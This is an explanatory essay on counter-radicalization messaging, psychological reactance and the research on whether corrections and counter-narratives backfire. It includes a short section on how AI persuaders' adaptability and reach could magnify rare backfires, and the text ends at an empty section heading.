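# Reactance and backfire in counter-radicalization messaging, and what they mean for AI persuaders

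## What counter-messaging is and why backfire is feared

Counter-messaging refers to campaigns intended to turn people away from violent extremism, either by attacking an extremist group's story or by offering a different one. Governments pay for much of it, and charities, clerics, former extremists and social media companies often help produce or deliver it. It has been a standard part of counter-terrorism policy for about a decade. For about as long, critics have warned that it may backfire, making some of its audience more sympathetic to extremists than they would otherwise have been.

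Extremism need not involve violence. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of experiments, describes extremism as a belief system at the outer edges of what a society thinks. It Describes this as becoming violent extremism when the believer thinks violence against an out-group is effective. *Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism* (Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 2025) defines violent extremism more broadly, as any belief, attitude, intention or behaviour that supports violence for political, ideological, social or religious ends. This definition includes people who approve of a bombing as well as those who carry it out.

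The European Commission defined radicalization in 2005 as people "embracing opinions, views and ideas which could lead to acts of terrorism". The review *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* stresses the word "could", because holding such views and committing terrorism are separate outcomes. The same distinction between belief and behaviour applies to leaving extremism. Deradicalization means giving up extremist beliefs, and often an identity along with them. Disengagement is a change of behaviour, and Maiberg (2026), in *Why do we not have successful deradicalisation programmes?*, notes that it need not involve a change in ideology. Someone who leaves a militant group for the sake of a marriage but keeps all the group's opinions has disengaged without deradicalizing.

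### Belief and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe belief and action as two separate pyramids. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people with no view of the conflict. Above them are people who sympathize with radical action, then people who justify it, and at the top people who feel a personal moral duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who take no action, through legal activists and radicals who break the law, to terrorists. People can skip levels in either pyramid, so a person can become a terrorist without ever having been an activist.

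*QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) estimates the gap between holding radical beliefs and acting on them. In repeated polls, about 3 percent of US Muslims agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation, which the two psychologists projected to about 75,000 people. Fewer than 100 US Muslims had links to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. The 75,000 figure is rough, because the poll they cite had 211 respondents, 3 percent of whom is about six people, and "jihad" can also mean an inner, spiritual struggle. But even if the figure were ten times too high, the gap would still be very wide. It is also wide for QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a satanic elite. In a December 2020 poll, 17 percent of US adults endorsed its central claim, while by late February 2021 researchers had counted 56 followers who had committed an ideologically motivated crime. Even among people who state an intention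 to commit violence, fewer than 1 percent go on to act, according to *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, the protocol for a systematic review.

McCauley and Moskalenko told START, a terrorism research consortium in Maryland, that many people also join in radical action without holding radical ideas. Michael Jones writes in *Assessing Communications-Based Activities to Prevent and Counter Violent Extremism*, a commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, that some recruits adopt the ideology only after joining, to justify what they have already done.

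So a message can change opinions without preventing violence, and a programme can end someone's violence without changing their opinions. Moskalenko and McCauley conclude that governments should police actions, not opinions. That may go too far, because what people believe the public thinks can itself encourage or restrain violence. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) now want researchers to take this influence more seriously.

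### Messages and audiences

A counter-narrative challenges an extremist group's claims or story. One example is the US State Department's "Run—do not walk to ISIS land", a sarcastic invitation to the territory of Islamic State (ISIS). Others are serious arguments. Carthy and colleagues give the example of an extremist retelling the plagues of Egypt as proof that killing innocent people may serve a righteous goal. The protocol for *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* suggests replying that God, not Moses, sent the plagues, so the story doesn't give people permission to kill.

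An alternative narrative offers a non-violent outlook without mentioning the extremist one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government ran the Shared Values Initiative in several Muslim countries, showing videos of Muslims living happily in the United States. Hassan and colleagues use it as their example of an alternative narrative because the videos promoted openness and inclusion without disputing any particular claim. Many real campaigns mix the two approaches.

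Practitioners also sort their work by audience. Primary prevention is for the general public and includes civic education and lessons in judging online material. Secondary prevention is for people who show early signs of radicalization or have known risk factors. The Austrian campaign *Jamal al-Khatib – My Path!* came close to secondary prevention. Social workers, Islamic experts and former members of the movement made videos from real biographies for teenagers at risk and jihadist sympathizers, then started discussions with viewers in public and one to one. Tertiary prevention is for people already involved, often in prisons or rehabilitation centres, and messages are a small part of it. *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025) found 34 tertiary programmes in 22 countries that offered psychological help. Such programmes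 may also provide schooling and job training. People tend to call all tertiary programmes "deradicalization programmes", although some aim only at disengagement or a return to ordinary life.

In practice the intended audience is often vague. For *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) collected every public evaluation of a live campaign they could find, covering 25 campaigns. Fourteen were mostly for young people, some only 13 or 14 years old, and two were for the family and friends of people at risk. For eight campaigns, the evaluators stated no target audience.

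### How it became standard policy, and who pays

Campaigns of this sort existed before Islamic State, but that group's propaganda made them routine. Its videos of mass executions spread around the world, and by one estimate it drew up to 30,000 foreign fighters. In February 2015 President Obama announced an initiative for Countering Violent Extremism, and millions of dollars in federal grants went to community programmes in more than a dozen US cities. The same year France launched *Stop Djihadisme*, which combined website closures with videos and online information. The FBI put its own name on a campaign called *Don't Be a Puppet*. In May 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2354. *Counter-Narratives and the 'Backfire Effect'*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, reported that states agreed under the resolution to use counter-narratives against terrorist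 recruitment.

Governments or the EU funded twelve of the 25 campaigns that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, and the US government was involved in most of those twelve. Non-profit organizations funded three, a student competition backed by Facebook funded two, and eight had no clear sponsor. Twenty-one of the 25 campaigns dealt only with Islamist or jihadist extremism, and two dealt only with the far right. These proportions are a rough guide, because campaigns with a published evaluation are not a random sample.

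Jones links the appeal of counter-messaging for officials to demand for measures that a government can expand and count quickly, and that let it "be seen doing something". A Brookings commentary adds that counter-narratives also appeal to officials because they keep attention on extremists and away from the government conduct that feeds people's grievances.

### Why a good average can hide harm

The people who matter most to a counter-messaging campaign are few, hold their views firmly, and have reasons to distrust whoever is addressing them. Moskalenko and McCauley cite polling in which about a third of US Muslims believed that the war on terrorism is a war on Islam. Someone who believes that may well see a government video as part of the war. Psychologists would expect such a viewer to show reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel their freedom is threatened,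 in this case the freedom to make up their own minds.

Most people who see a counter-messaging campaign are unlikely to join an extremist group. A critic in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy site, complained that too many campaigns reach an audience that already opposes violent extremism. This wastes money and distorts the results. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and sympathy for an extremist group, measured on a seven-point scale, falls by a tenth of a point in 990 of them and rises by a full point in the other ten. The average falls by 0.089 points, which looks like a modest success, but the campaign failed if those ten were the only viewers who might join the group.

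*Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues, 2020) reported such a pattern among 886 American Muslims. Counter-narratives slightly lowered support for Islamic State on average but raised it among people with a strong need for firm, unambiguous answers, a trait the researchers treated as a marker of risk. They advised policymakers to give up counter-narratives altogether. One online survey in which half the participants had a postgraduate degree is thin support for such broad advice, but the study made an old suspicion testable.

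In April 2015, two months after the White House announcement, the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS, 2015) warned that counter-narratives might at worst have the opposite of their intended effect. The harm might also extend beyond committed extremists. Hassan and colleagues allow that campaigns could give an extremist group free publicity or lower trust in government, and Moskalenko and McCauley argue that trying to suppress opinions creates grievances, which can radicalize people who would have stayed neutral.

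### What AI persuaders add

An AI persuader is an AI system that someone deploys to change what people believe or do, through single messages or conversation. Jones found some signs, mostly anecdotal, that slow, highly tailored work helps, especially when it includes one-to-one discussion, but almost no research on how to offer it to large numbers of people. Chatbots are attractive because they could in principle offer it at that scale. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, lists personal replies at scale and users feeling less judged among the possible benefits, but notes that such tools remain largely untested in this field.

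The same two properties, adaptation and reach, make backfire more worrying. An official can read a poster before approving it, but a conversational system produces different words for each person. The rare committed user, who raises unusual objections, may receive arguments that nobody on the design team has seen. Adaptation could also help if the system backs off at the first sign of anger, as a good youth worker would, but whether it does needs to be tested.

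An AI persuader's reach multiplies its effects, good or bad. A youth worker's poor approach affects one caseload, but a flaw in an AI system can recur wherever people use it. If a system hardened the views of one user in a thousand, that would be a thousand people among a million users, and the average effect might still look excellent. Past campaigns offer limited guidance because Treacy and colleagues left out projects that consisted only of one-to-one messaging, and Hassan and colleagues excluded one-to-one work.

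### Randomized trials and effect sizes

Researchers can't observe what people who read a message would have thought without it, so a randomized trial tests whether the message helped or harmed by comparing them with a control group. Bélanger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of ten short texts. Nine were counter-narratives, one for each combination of three speakers (the US government, an imam and an Islamic State defector) and three themes (social, political and religious). The tenth was a control text of about the same length on the history of political systems. Everyone then rated five statements about Islamic State, such as "I would consider joining this group", from 1 to 7.

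Because readers were assigned to texts at random, the groups should have been alike on average in age, piety, earlier sympathies and every other trait, measured or not. If support afterwards differs by more than chance would normally produce, the text is the likely cause. This method compares groups, so it cannot show what a text did to any one person. To check whether the message harms people at risk, researchers compare those who read it with similar people who read the control text.

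The standardized effect size puts the difference between the two groups' averages on a common scale by dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. In the study by Bélanger and colleagues, the standard deviation of support for Islamic State was 1.55 points, so a drop of 0.31 points would be an effect of 0.2, which is small by a common convention that counts 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would put about 58 percent of the people who read the message below the control group's average, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

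Standardizing scores lets reviewers combine studies that used different questionnaires, but it doesn't show which questionnaire matters. Carthy and colleagues pooled outcomes across 19 studies and found a small effect overall. Counter-narratives reduced hostility to out-groups and favouritism towards people's own group, but the evidence on intent to act violently was sparse and inconclusive.

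## Psychological reactance: the theory and its measurement

Psychological reactance is the usual explanation for why a message might backfire. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966 to explain everyday puzzles, such as why children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask, why people can dislike receiving a favour, and why propaganda so often fails. He proposed that people care about having a choice as well as about what they choose. Pressure to choose one way makes them want to protect their freedom to choose, so they may resist a message even when they don't object to its content.

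### Brehm's theory in four steps

Reactance starts with a freedom that a person believes they have. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that this can be a freedom to act, to feel or to hold an opinion, and that the person has to know about it and feel able to use it. In counter-messaging, the freedom at stake is likely to be the freedom to watch what they like, to condemn their government's wars, or to decide for themselves who is telling the truth. It is rarely the freedom to join an armed group, because most viewers have no wish to join one.

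The next element is a threat, which makes that freedom harder to use, whereas a ban removes it outright. Advice, warnings and pleas can be threats in this sense, and so can kind acts. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a favour that comes with pressure to return it.

The threat arouses reactance, which is unpleasant and makes people want their freedom back. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) contrasts reactance, in which people still think they can change their situation, with learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when they conclude that they can't.

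The last step is restoring the freedom, most directly by doing the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study of college students after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Those who had become too young to drink legally drank more. People can also respond less directly. They watch others do the forbidden thing or encourage them to, insult whoever sent the message, come to like the forbidden option more, or deny that there is a problem. Suppose a charity tells a teenager to stop watching an extremist preacher. He might watch more of the preacher's videos, but he might also encourage a friend who shares them, or call the charity a government stooge and then lose interest in the preacher. An evaluator who counted only his video views would miss his encouragement of the friend. If the evaluator counted only insults to the charity, the message would look like a failure even if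 the teenager had lost interest in the preacher.

### What makes reactance stronger

Reactance grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. Brehm also expected it to be stronger when nothing else could meet the same need, though few researchers have tested this. An extremist forum that is a lonely person's only company would be an example. Reactance also increases when the speaker obviously intends to persuade or has power over the audience.

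Giving reasons for a restriction may only delay the reaction. In experiments that Steindl and colleagues describe, people imagined being refused a visit to a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rate rose immediately if the refusal seemed inappropriate, and later if they had been given a reason for it. Another experiment in their review found that people tend to rationalize a restriction that is certain to take effect and to resist one that might not. This is a problem for counter-messaging, because a video can put pressure on viewers but can't compel them.

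People can also feel reactance on behalf of others. Participants from more collectivist backgrounds, such as Bosnians and Croatians, felt this vicarious reactance more strongly than Germans and Austrians, especially when the person being restricted belonged to their own group. A campaign for young Muslims at risk could therefore anger older Muslims who were not its intended audience.

Machines can provoke reactance too. In experiments published in 2009 and 2011, Roubroeks and colleagues gave people energy-saving advice as text alone, text with a picture of a robot, or text with a short film of the robot. People reported more threat and reactance when the adviser seemed more capable of human-like social behaviour. Those robots could not hold a conversation, so the result is only preliminary evidence about AI persuaders.

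The effect of repeated pressure is unsettled. Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed a "reactive spiral", in which anger left over from one message makes people quicker to see a threat in the next. Schumpe and colleagues, however, found that people who had vented their reactance at one message resisted the following one less. The disagreement matters a good deal for conversations, where one attempt at persuasion follows another within seconds.

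### How researchers measure it

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, and Reynolds-Tylus notes that citing reactance whenever a message failed became too common. This reasoning was circular, since the only evidence of reactance was the failure it was supposed to explain.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested a direct measure of reactance in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. Participants read a message and rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them. They also wrote down what they had been thinking while reading. Coders split the writing into single thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and then anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained.

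Dillard and Shen then compared four statistical models, which treated reactance as anger alone, negative thoughts alone, two separate processes with their own effects, or a single state made up of both. The single-state model fitted best, and Stephen Rains reached the same result in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants. The model may not fit every case, though. Anger and negative thoughts were not associated in one study of messages that appealed to guilt.

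Anger and negative thoughts alone don't show reactance, because bad grammar, a weak argument or an insult can produce both. Researchers therefore also measure whether readers felt their freedom was threatened. Dillard and Shen's scale asks them how much the message threatened their freedom to choose, and how much it tried to make a decision for them, manipulate them and pressure them.

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) is a small example of the method. In April 2021, 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 saw what looked like a tweet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine" and others "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine". Felt threat averaged 3.09 on a seven-point scale after the polite request and 3.97 after the order. People who felt more threatened showed more reactance, and those who showed more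 reactance had less favorable views of the vaccines. The researchers had hoped that a joke would soften the order, but it did not, and on balance the joke itself increased reactance. This is a reason for caution about making more sarcastic videos like "ISIS land".

These questions measure state reactance, which is a response to a particular message. Trait reactance is a lasting disposition to see threats to one's freedom and resist them. The most widely used scale for it is the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, and *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists some of its statements, including "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". In one experiment on COVID-19 vaccination, a message that called vaccination mandatory aroused more state reactance than one that called it voluntary, but only among people high in trait reactance.

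Critics say that trait scales explain little of how people respond and may partly measure general negative feeling. Researchers also disagree about how many separate tendencies the Hong scale measures. The scale is still useful because an evaluator can give it to people before they see a message, then check whether the most reactant did worse than similar people who did not see the message.

### Dissonance, motivated reasoning and plain disagreement

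Reactance is easy to confuse with other reasons for rejecting a message. For example, a student who despises an extremist group might see a poster ordering students never to look at its propaganda. His response is reactance alone if he agrees with the poster about the group but resents the order and thinks nobody else should decide what he reads.

Cognitive dissonance is discomfort at a conflict among one's own beliefs and actions. Brehm's theory grew out of dissonance research, but dissonance can arise without a threat to a freedom. For example, a man who thinks it wrong to kill civilians learns that a group he once gave money to has bombed a market. He accepts the news and feels terrible about the donation, though nobody is pressing him to draw any conclusion. If he later persuades himself that the market was a military target, he is engaging in motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence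 to reach the conclusion one wants.

Motivated reasoning can also occur without guilt or anger. Suppose a mother reads two reports about the charity her son works for, one calling it a front for militants and the other clearing it, and she looks for mistakes only in the first. She has done nothing that conflicts with her beliefs, and nobody has told her what to think.

People can also reject a message without reactance, simply because they disagree with it. A researcher might read a leaflet that blames terrorism mainly on poverty, think the data show otherwise, and put it down. A gentler tone might win over the student with the poster, but the researcher would need better evidence. An evaluator who knows only that a message failed can't tell whether the cause was reactance or disagreement.

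### How much controlling language matters

Li Zixi and Jingyuan Jolie Shi of Hong Kong Baptist University combined research from 2005 to 2024 in *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025). Their meta-analyses cover 28 articles, 33 studies and 146 effect sizes. Controlling language, compared with milder wording, raised anger (r = .21), negative thoughts (r = .17) and reactance (r = .20). Whether a message stressed the gains from following advice or the losses from ignoring it made no significant difference.

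The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. For two groups of equal size, an r of .20 corresponds to a standardized effect size of about 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the controlling version will show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference. So the effect is real, but many readers of the controlling version show less reactance than many readers of the mild one.

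Li and Shi also estimated the correlation between reactance and persuasion, which was −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts. If readers were split into an angrier half and a calmer half, the correlation for anger would mean that about 57 in 100 of the angrier readers were less persuaded than the typical reader, compared with about 43 in 100 of the calmer ones.

These last figures do not show that anger caused the resistance. People who opposed the advice from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade. Even if reactance were fully responsible, the loss from controlling language would be small. Multiplying the two links, .20 and roughly −.20, gives −.04, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This rough estimate compares controlling language with a milder message, not with no message at all.

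Hong Kong Baptist University's publicists went well beyond this in *Ditch the directives*, writing that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message recommends. A negative correlation can't establish that, because the angry readers could all have moved towards the message's position, just less far than the calm ones.

In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Their results broadly supported the same chain from controlling language to felt threat, reactance and weaker persuasion, but varied widely from study to study. The reliance on health research limits how well these results apply to counter-radicalization. Smokers may resent a doctor's nagging, but they seldom suspect the doctor of spying on them, as people who receive counter-radicalization messages might suspect the sender.

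### One message in two wordings

The science journalist Karina Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the features Ma and colleagues looked for in controlling messages included commands such as "must", absolute claims, exclamation marks and explicit denials of choice. Milder messages use words like "could" and "consider". The table applies this to an invented message against recruitment.

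| Controlling wording | Autonomy-respecting wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "You must stop watching these videos now!" | "You may have seen some of these videos." | An observation replaces a command and an exclamation mark. |
| "Recruiters promise a home and a wage. Former members say the group took their passports." | "Recruiters promise a home and a wage. Former members say the group took their passports." | Nothing. The facts stay the same. |
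| "It is impossible to deny that the recruiters are lying." | "You could compare the promise with what former members describe." | An invitation to judge replaces an absolute claim. |
| "Only an idiot would join." | "We think joining would be a mistake." | An open statement of opinion replaces an insult. |
| "If they contact you, you have to report it." | "If they contact you, you could block them, talk to someone you trust or call our helpline." | Several options replace a single compulsory one. |
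| "You have no choice." | "What you conclude is up to you." | A reminder of the reader's freedom replaces a denial of it. |

The milder version still says that joining would be a mistake. Dropping that sentence would probably make the message less persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design. Messages that stated their conclusion were somewhat more persuasive than messages that left it out (r = .10), and explicit arguments did better than implicit ones (r = .14). Adding a phrase such as "but you are free to refuse" to a request helped more than most choices (r = .175), though its effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from about zero to .35.

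The last row of the table is the most doubtful. Reminders of freedom at the end of a message can reduce the threat people feel after forceful wording, but Rosenberg and colleagues warn that they can be useless or even counterproductive after an already mild message. Joining a banned organization is also a crime in many countries, so telling readers that the decision to join is theirs would mislead them. A reminder can instead say that they are free to reach their own conclusion about the group.

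Where a threat to freedom appears in a message may also matter. In a 2006 study by Paul Silvia, a threat at the start led readers to argue with the message and doubt its source, and their disagreement lasted. When the threat came at the end, readers disagreed at first, but the effect faded. On that evidence, "You must stop watching these videos now!" is a particularly bad opening line. But Ma and colleagues found that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so a writer can't score a message simply by counting its commands.

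### Reactance without a change for the worse

A message can annoy people and still persuade them. Suppose its argument alone would lower support for an extremist group by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but resentment at its tone raises support by 0.1. Support still falls by 0.2, and would rise only if the resentment had a larger effect than the argument. Statisticians call the change that occurs through reactance an indirect effect and the overall change the total effect. The two can have opposite signs, as they do here.

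Researchers often report only the indirect effect. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, for example, the harm controlling language did to attitudes was indirect. *Examining the boomerang effect in promoting influenza vaccination*, a 2025 conference paper on an experiment with 648 US adults, even defines a boomerang effect as a correlation between reactance and the intention to refuse the vaccine. That correlation could appear even if every version of the message made people more willing to be vaccinated. Bélanger and colleagues also drew on reactance theory, but their evidence of harm came from comparing support for Islamic State after people read different texts.

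Several studies found that conservatives or climate sceptics in the United States felt reactance when they read that nearly all climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) then pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants in total, to measure how such messages affected attitudes overall. Every experiment had a control group that saw no climate message. The messages moved attitudes slightly in the intended direction, with a standardized effect of 0.09. The estimate was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference small enough to be chance.

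The figure for conservatives was barely distinguishable from zero, and Rode and colleagues calculated that the effect on conservatives in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.19. A particular message might therefore do slight harm, and the average could still include a few committed sceptics who moved the other way. But if reactance reliably turned people against a message, the effect should have appeared in an average across thousands of them.

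*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* measured both defiance and intentions. Between April and September 2020, it recruited people from 89 countries and gave them a controlling message, a message that supported their autonomy, or no message. According to *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset*, the controlling message left people feeling more defiant than the autonomy-supportive one did, but neither changed how much they intended to keep their distance. The controlling message also made people more inclined to see distancing as a way to avoid shame and other people's disapproval, and those who saw it that way had weaker long-term intentions to distance.

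## What counts as a backfire

A message backfires when it leaves people with a worse outcome than the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the message. Provoking defiance, as the controlling message about social distancing did, is not by itself a backfire.

### The definition

Among people who share some trait x, the effect of a message is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

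Y is the outcome, such as a person's support for an armed group on a scale from 1 to 7. Y(1) is the score that person would give after seeing the message, and Y(0) is the score they would give at the same moment if they hadn't seen it. The difference is the message's effect on that person. E is the expected value, here the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". The trait x might be distrust of the government or earlier sympathy for the group. If x covers everyone, the expression is the overall average effect.

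Higher scores are worse on this scale, so a result above zero means the message backfired among people with trait x. If Y were willingness to call a helpline, a result below zero would mean a backfire.

A trial can compare only group averages. Guess and Coppock (2018) explain in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that if a group's average moves the wrong way by more than chance can explain, the message must have backfired for at least some members. Even when the average improves, some members may still have moved the wrong way. Guess and Coppock suggest a partial check, comparing how widely the answers spread in each group. A message that lowers most people's support and raises a few people's should produce a wider spread than in the control group, although other patterns can too.

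### Five results that are easy to confuse

The table gives invented results for five campaigns. Each score is the average support for an armed group on a scale from 1 to 7. The "distrustful" are the 10% of the audience who distrust the government.

| Campaign | Group | Before | A month later, without the message | A month later, with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
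| B | Everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| B | Distrustful | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.7 |
| C | Everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| C | Distrustful | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| D | Everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| D | Distrustful | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| E | Everyone | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |

Campaign A backfired on average. Campaign B backfired among distrustful viewers, but support fell by 0.3 points among everyone else, so its overall result is identical to C's. Campaign C reduced support among distrustful viewers too, but by less than among others. Researchers would say that distrust "moderated" C's effect, which a hurried reader could mistake for a backfire. Campaign D wasted money because it had no effect, but it didn't harden anyone's views.

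In campaign E, support rose from 2.0 to 2.4 among people who saw the message, perhaps because an air strike killed civilians that month. Without the message, support would have risen to 2.6, so the campaign helped. An evaluator who had only the before and after scores would call the campaign a backfire and might shut it down.

Some recent research uses "backfire" loosely. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) counts a backfire whenever someone's belief moves away from the truth after a correction, and reports rates of 39.3 percent for one style of fact-check and 13.6 percent for another. The gap between the styles may be informative, but neither rate shows that a fact-check did harm, because people's answers also drift when nobody corrects them. *Unmasking the Backfire Effect* (Chang, 2026) looks for backfire in toxic replies to fact-checks on social media. Such replies are a sign of anger, but their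 writers may have been just as convinced of the claim before reading the fact-check.

### Harms that a belief score misses

A message can do damage without changing support for an extremist group, for example by making the audience trust the speaker less. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, found that people's prior beliefs were related to how reliable they judged an automated fact-checker to be after it corrected them. Suppose a clumsy video from a helpline annoys a young man without changing his opinion of the group. If he wants to leave the group a year later, he may not call the helpline.

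A campaign can also do harm by introducing people to the claim it rebuts, since it usually has to repeat the claim and some viewers will never have heard it. For example, viewers can learn that a group offers wages from a video that disputes a recruiter's promise of them. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on health misinformation, describes studies in which interventions may have done more harm than good among people who had not encountered the misinformation before. It also cites evidence that fact-checks and media literacy tips can make people more suspicious of true information.

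A campaign could also stigmatize a whole community. If every video about extremism is addressed to Muslims, their neighbours and employers may conclude that Muslims are the suspects. Researchers who survey only the intended viewers would miss this, because the prejudice develops in other people.

The formula can cover all these harms if Y stands for trust in the helpline, knowledge of the group's claims or hostility towards Muslims. For stigma, the average also has to include people outside the target audience.

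### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Guess and Coppock trace the idea of backfire to 1944, when Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the idea famous.

In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story that quoted President Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the story included a correction saying that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq before the invasion. Among conservatives, agreement that Iraq had had such weapons was 32 percent without the correction and 64 percent with it. Among everyone else, it was 22 percent without the correction and 13 percent with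 it.

This was a comparison with a control group, so the result fits the definition of backfire. But the two groups had only 33 conservatives between them, so a handful of students account for the difference. The wording may also have mattered, because students had to agree or disagree with a statement that claimed both that Iraq had the weapons and that Saddam hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A conservative who had just read that the weapons were missing might have found the second claim a convenient explanation.

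Nyhan and Reifler tested more corrections on 197 students the following spring. One disputed the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue, and it backfired. Among 60 conservatives, 36 percent of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67 percent of those who did. A second test on Iraqi weapons used a simpler statement, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. A correction about stem cell research failed to persuade liberals but did not backfire. Nyhan and Reifler explained the two backfires by suggesting that people who argue hard against unwelcome news may end up with more arguments for their own side than they started with.

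Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, deliberately including polarized ones, and found no correction that backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85 percent of issues, moderates' on 96 percent and conservatives' on 83 percent. (Guess and Coppock, who count 36 of these tests, mention one backfire.)

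Guess and Coppock chose to run an experiment when tempers were high, in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. They showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs suggesting either that gun control reduces gun deaths and assaults or that it increases them. A control group saw no graphs. On average, neither supporters nor opponents of gun control shifted their views against the evidence, and answers were no more spread out in one group than in another. Two further experiments on other issues also found no backlash.

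### Why backfires appear and disappear

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The topics ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made of meat. Some participants then read corrections, and three weeks later everyone rated the claims again.

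In the first experiment, belief in a typical claim rose by at least two points in 12.65 percent of the people who had read a correction and in 24.03 percent of those who had not. Without that comparison, 12.65 percent would look like a substantial backfire rate. The second experiment had the same pattern, and unlike the first, it assigned people to groups at random. No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate of such increases among people who had read a correction than among those who had not.

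The apparent backfires were concentrated on claims with low test–retest reliability, meaning that people who saw no correction gave inconsistent answers when asked twice. The correlation between reliability and the backfire rate was −.61 in one experiment and −.73 in the other. Someone with no settled view of Marmite might answer 3 today and 6 in three weeks, and if they saw a correction in between, it would seem to have caused the change. In an earlier review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that single-question measures, which are usually less reliable than those with several questions, made up half of all measures but produced 81 percent of the reported backfires.

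Nyhan himself came to agree with the sceptics. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he points out that only two of the original five tests had backfired, and calls such effects "extremely rare in practice". He argues that false beliefs persist because the effects of corrections fade, politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims, and the people who need corrections seldom see them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level.

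A return to the earlier level of belief is fading, not backfire. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks, though reminders made them last longer. A chart that begins just after a correction would show belief in the falsehood rising, even if it never exceeded what it would have been without the correction.

Guess and Coppock report that in a 2014 study by Nyhan and others, correcting false beliefs about vaccines made vaccine-averse people less willing to vaccinate, and that a 2015 study replicated this. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) cites research by Nyhan and colleagues in which corrections reduced vaccine misperceptions without necessarily raising the intention to vaccinate. So a message can correct a false belief but have no effect on the behaviour it was meant to encourage, or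 even make that behaviour less likely.

### The newest evidence

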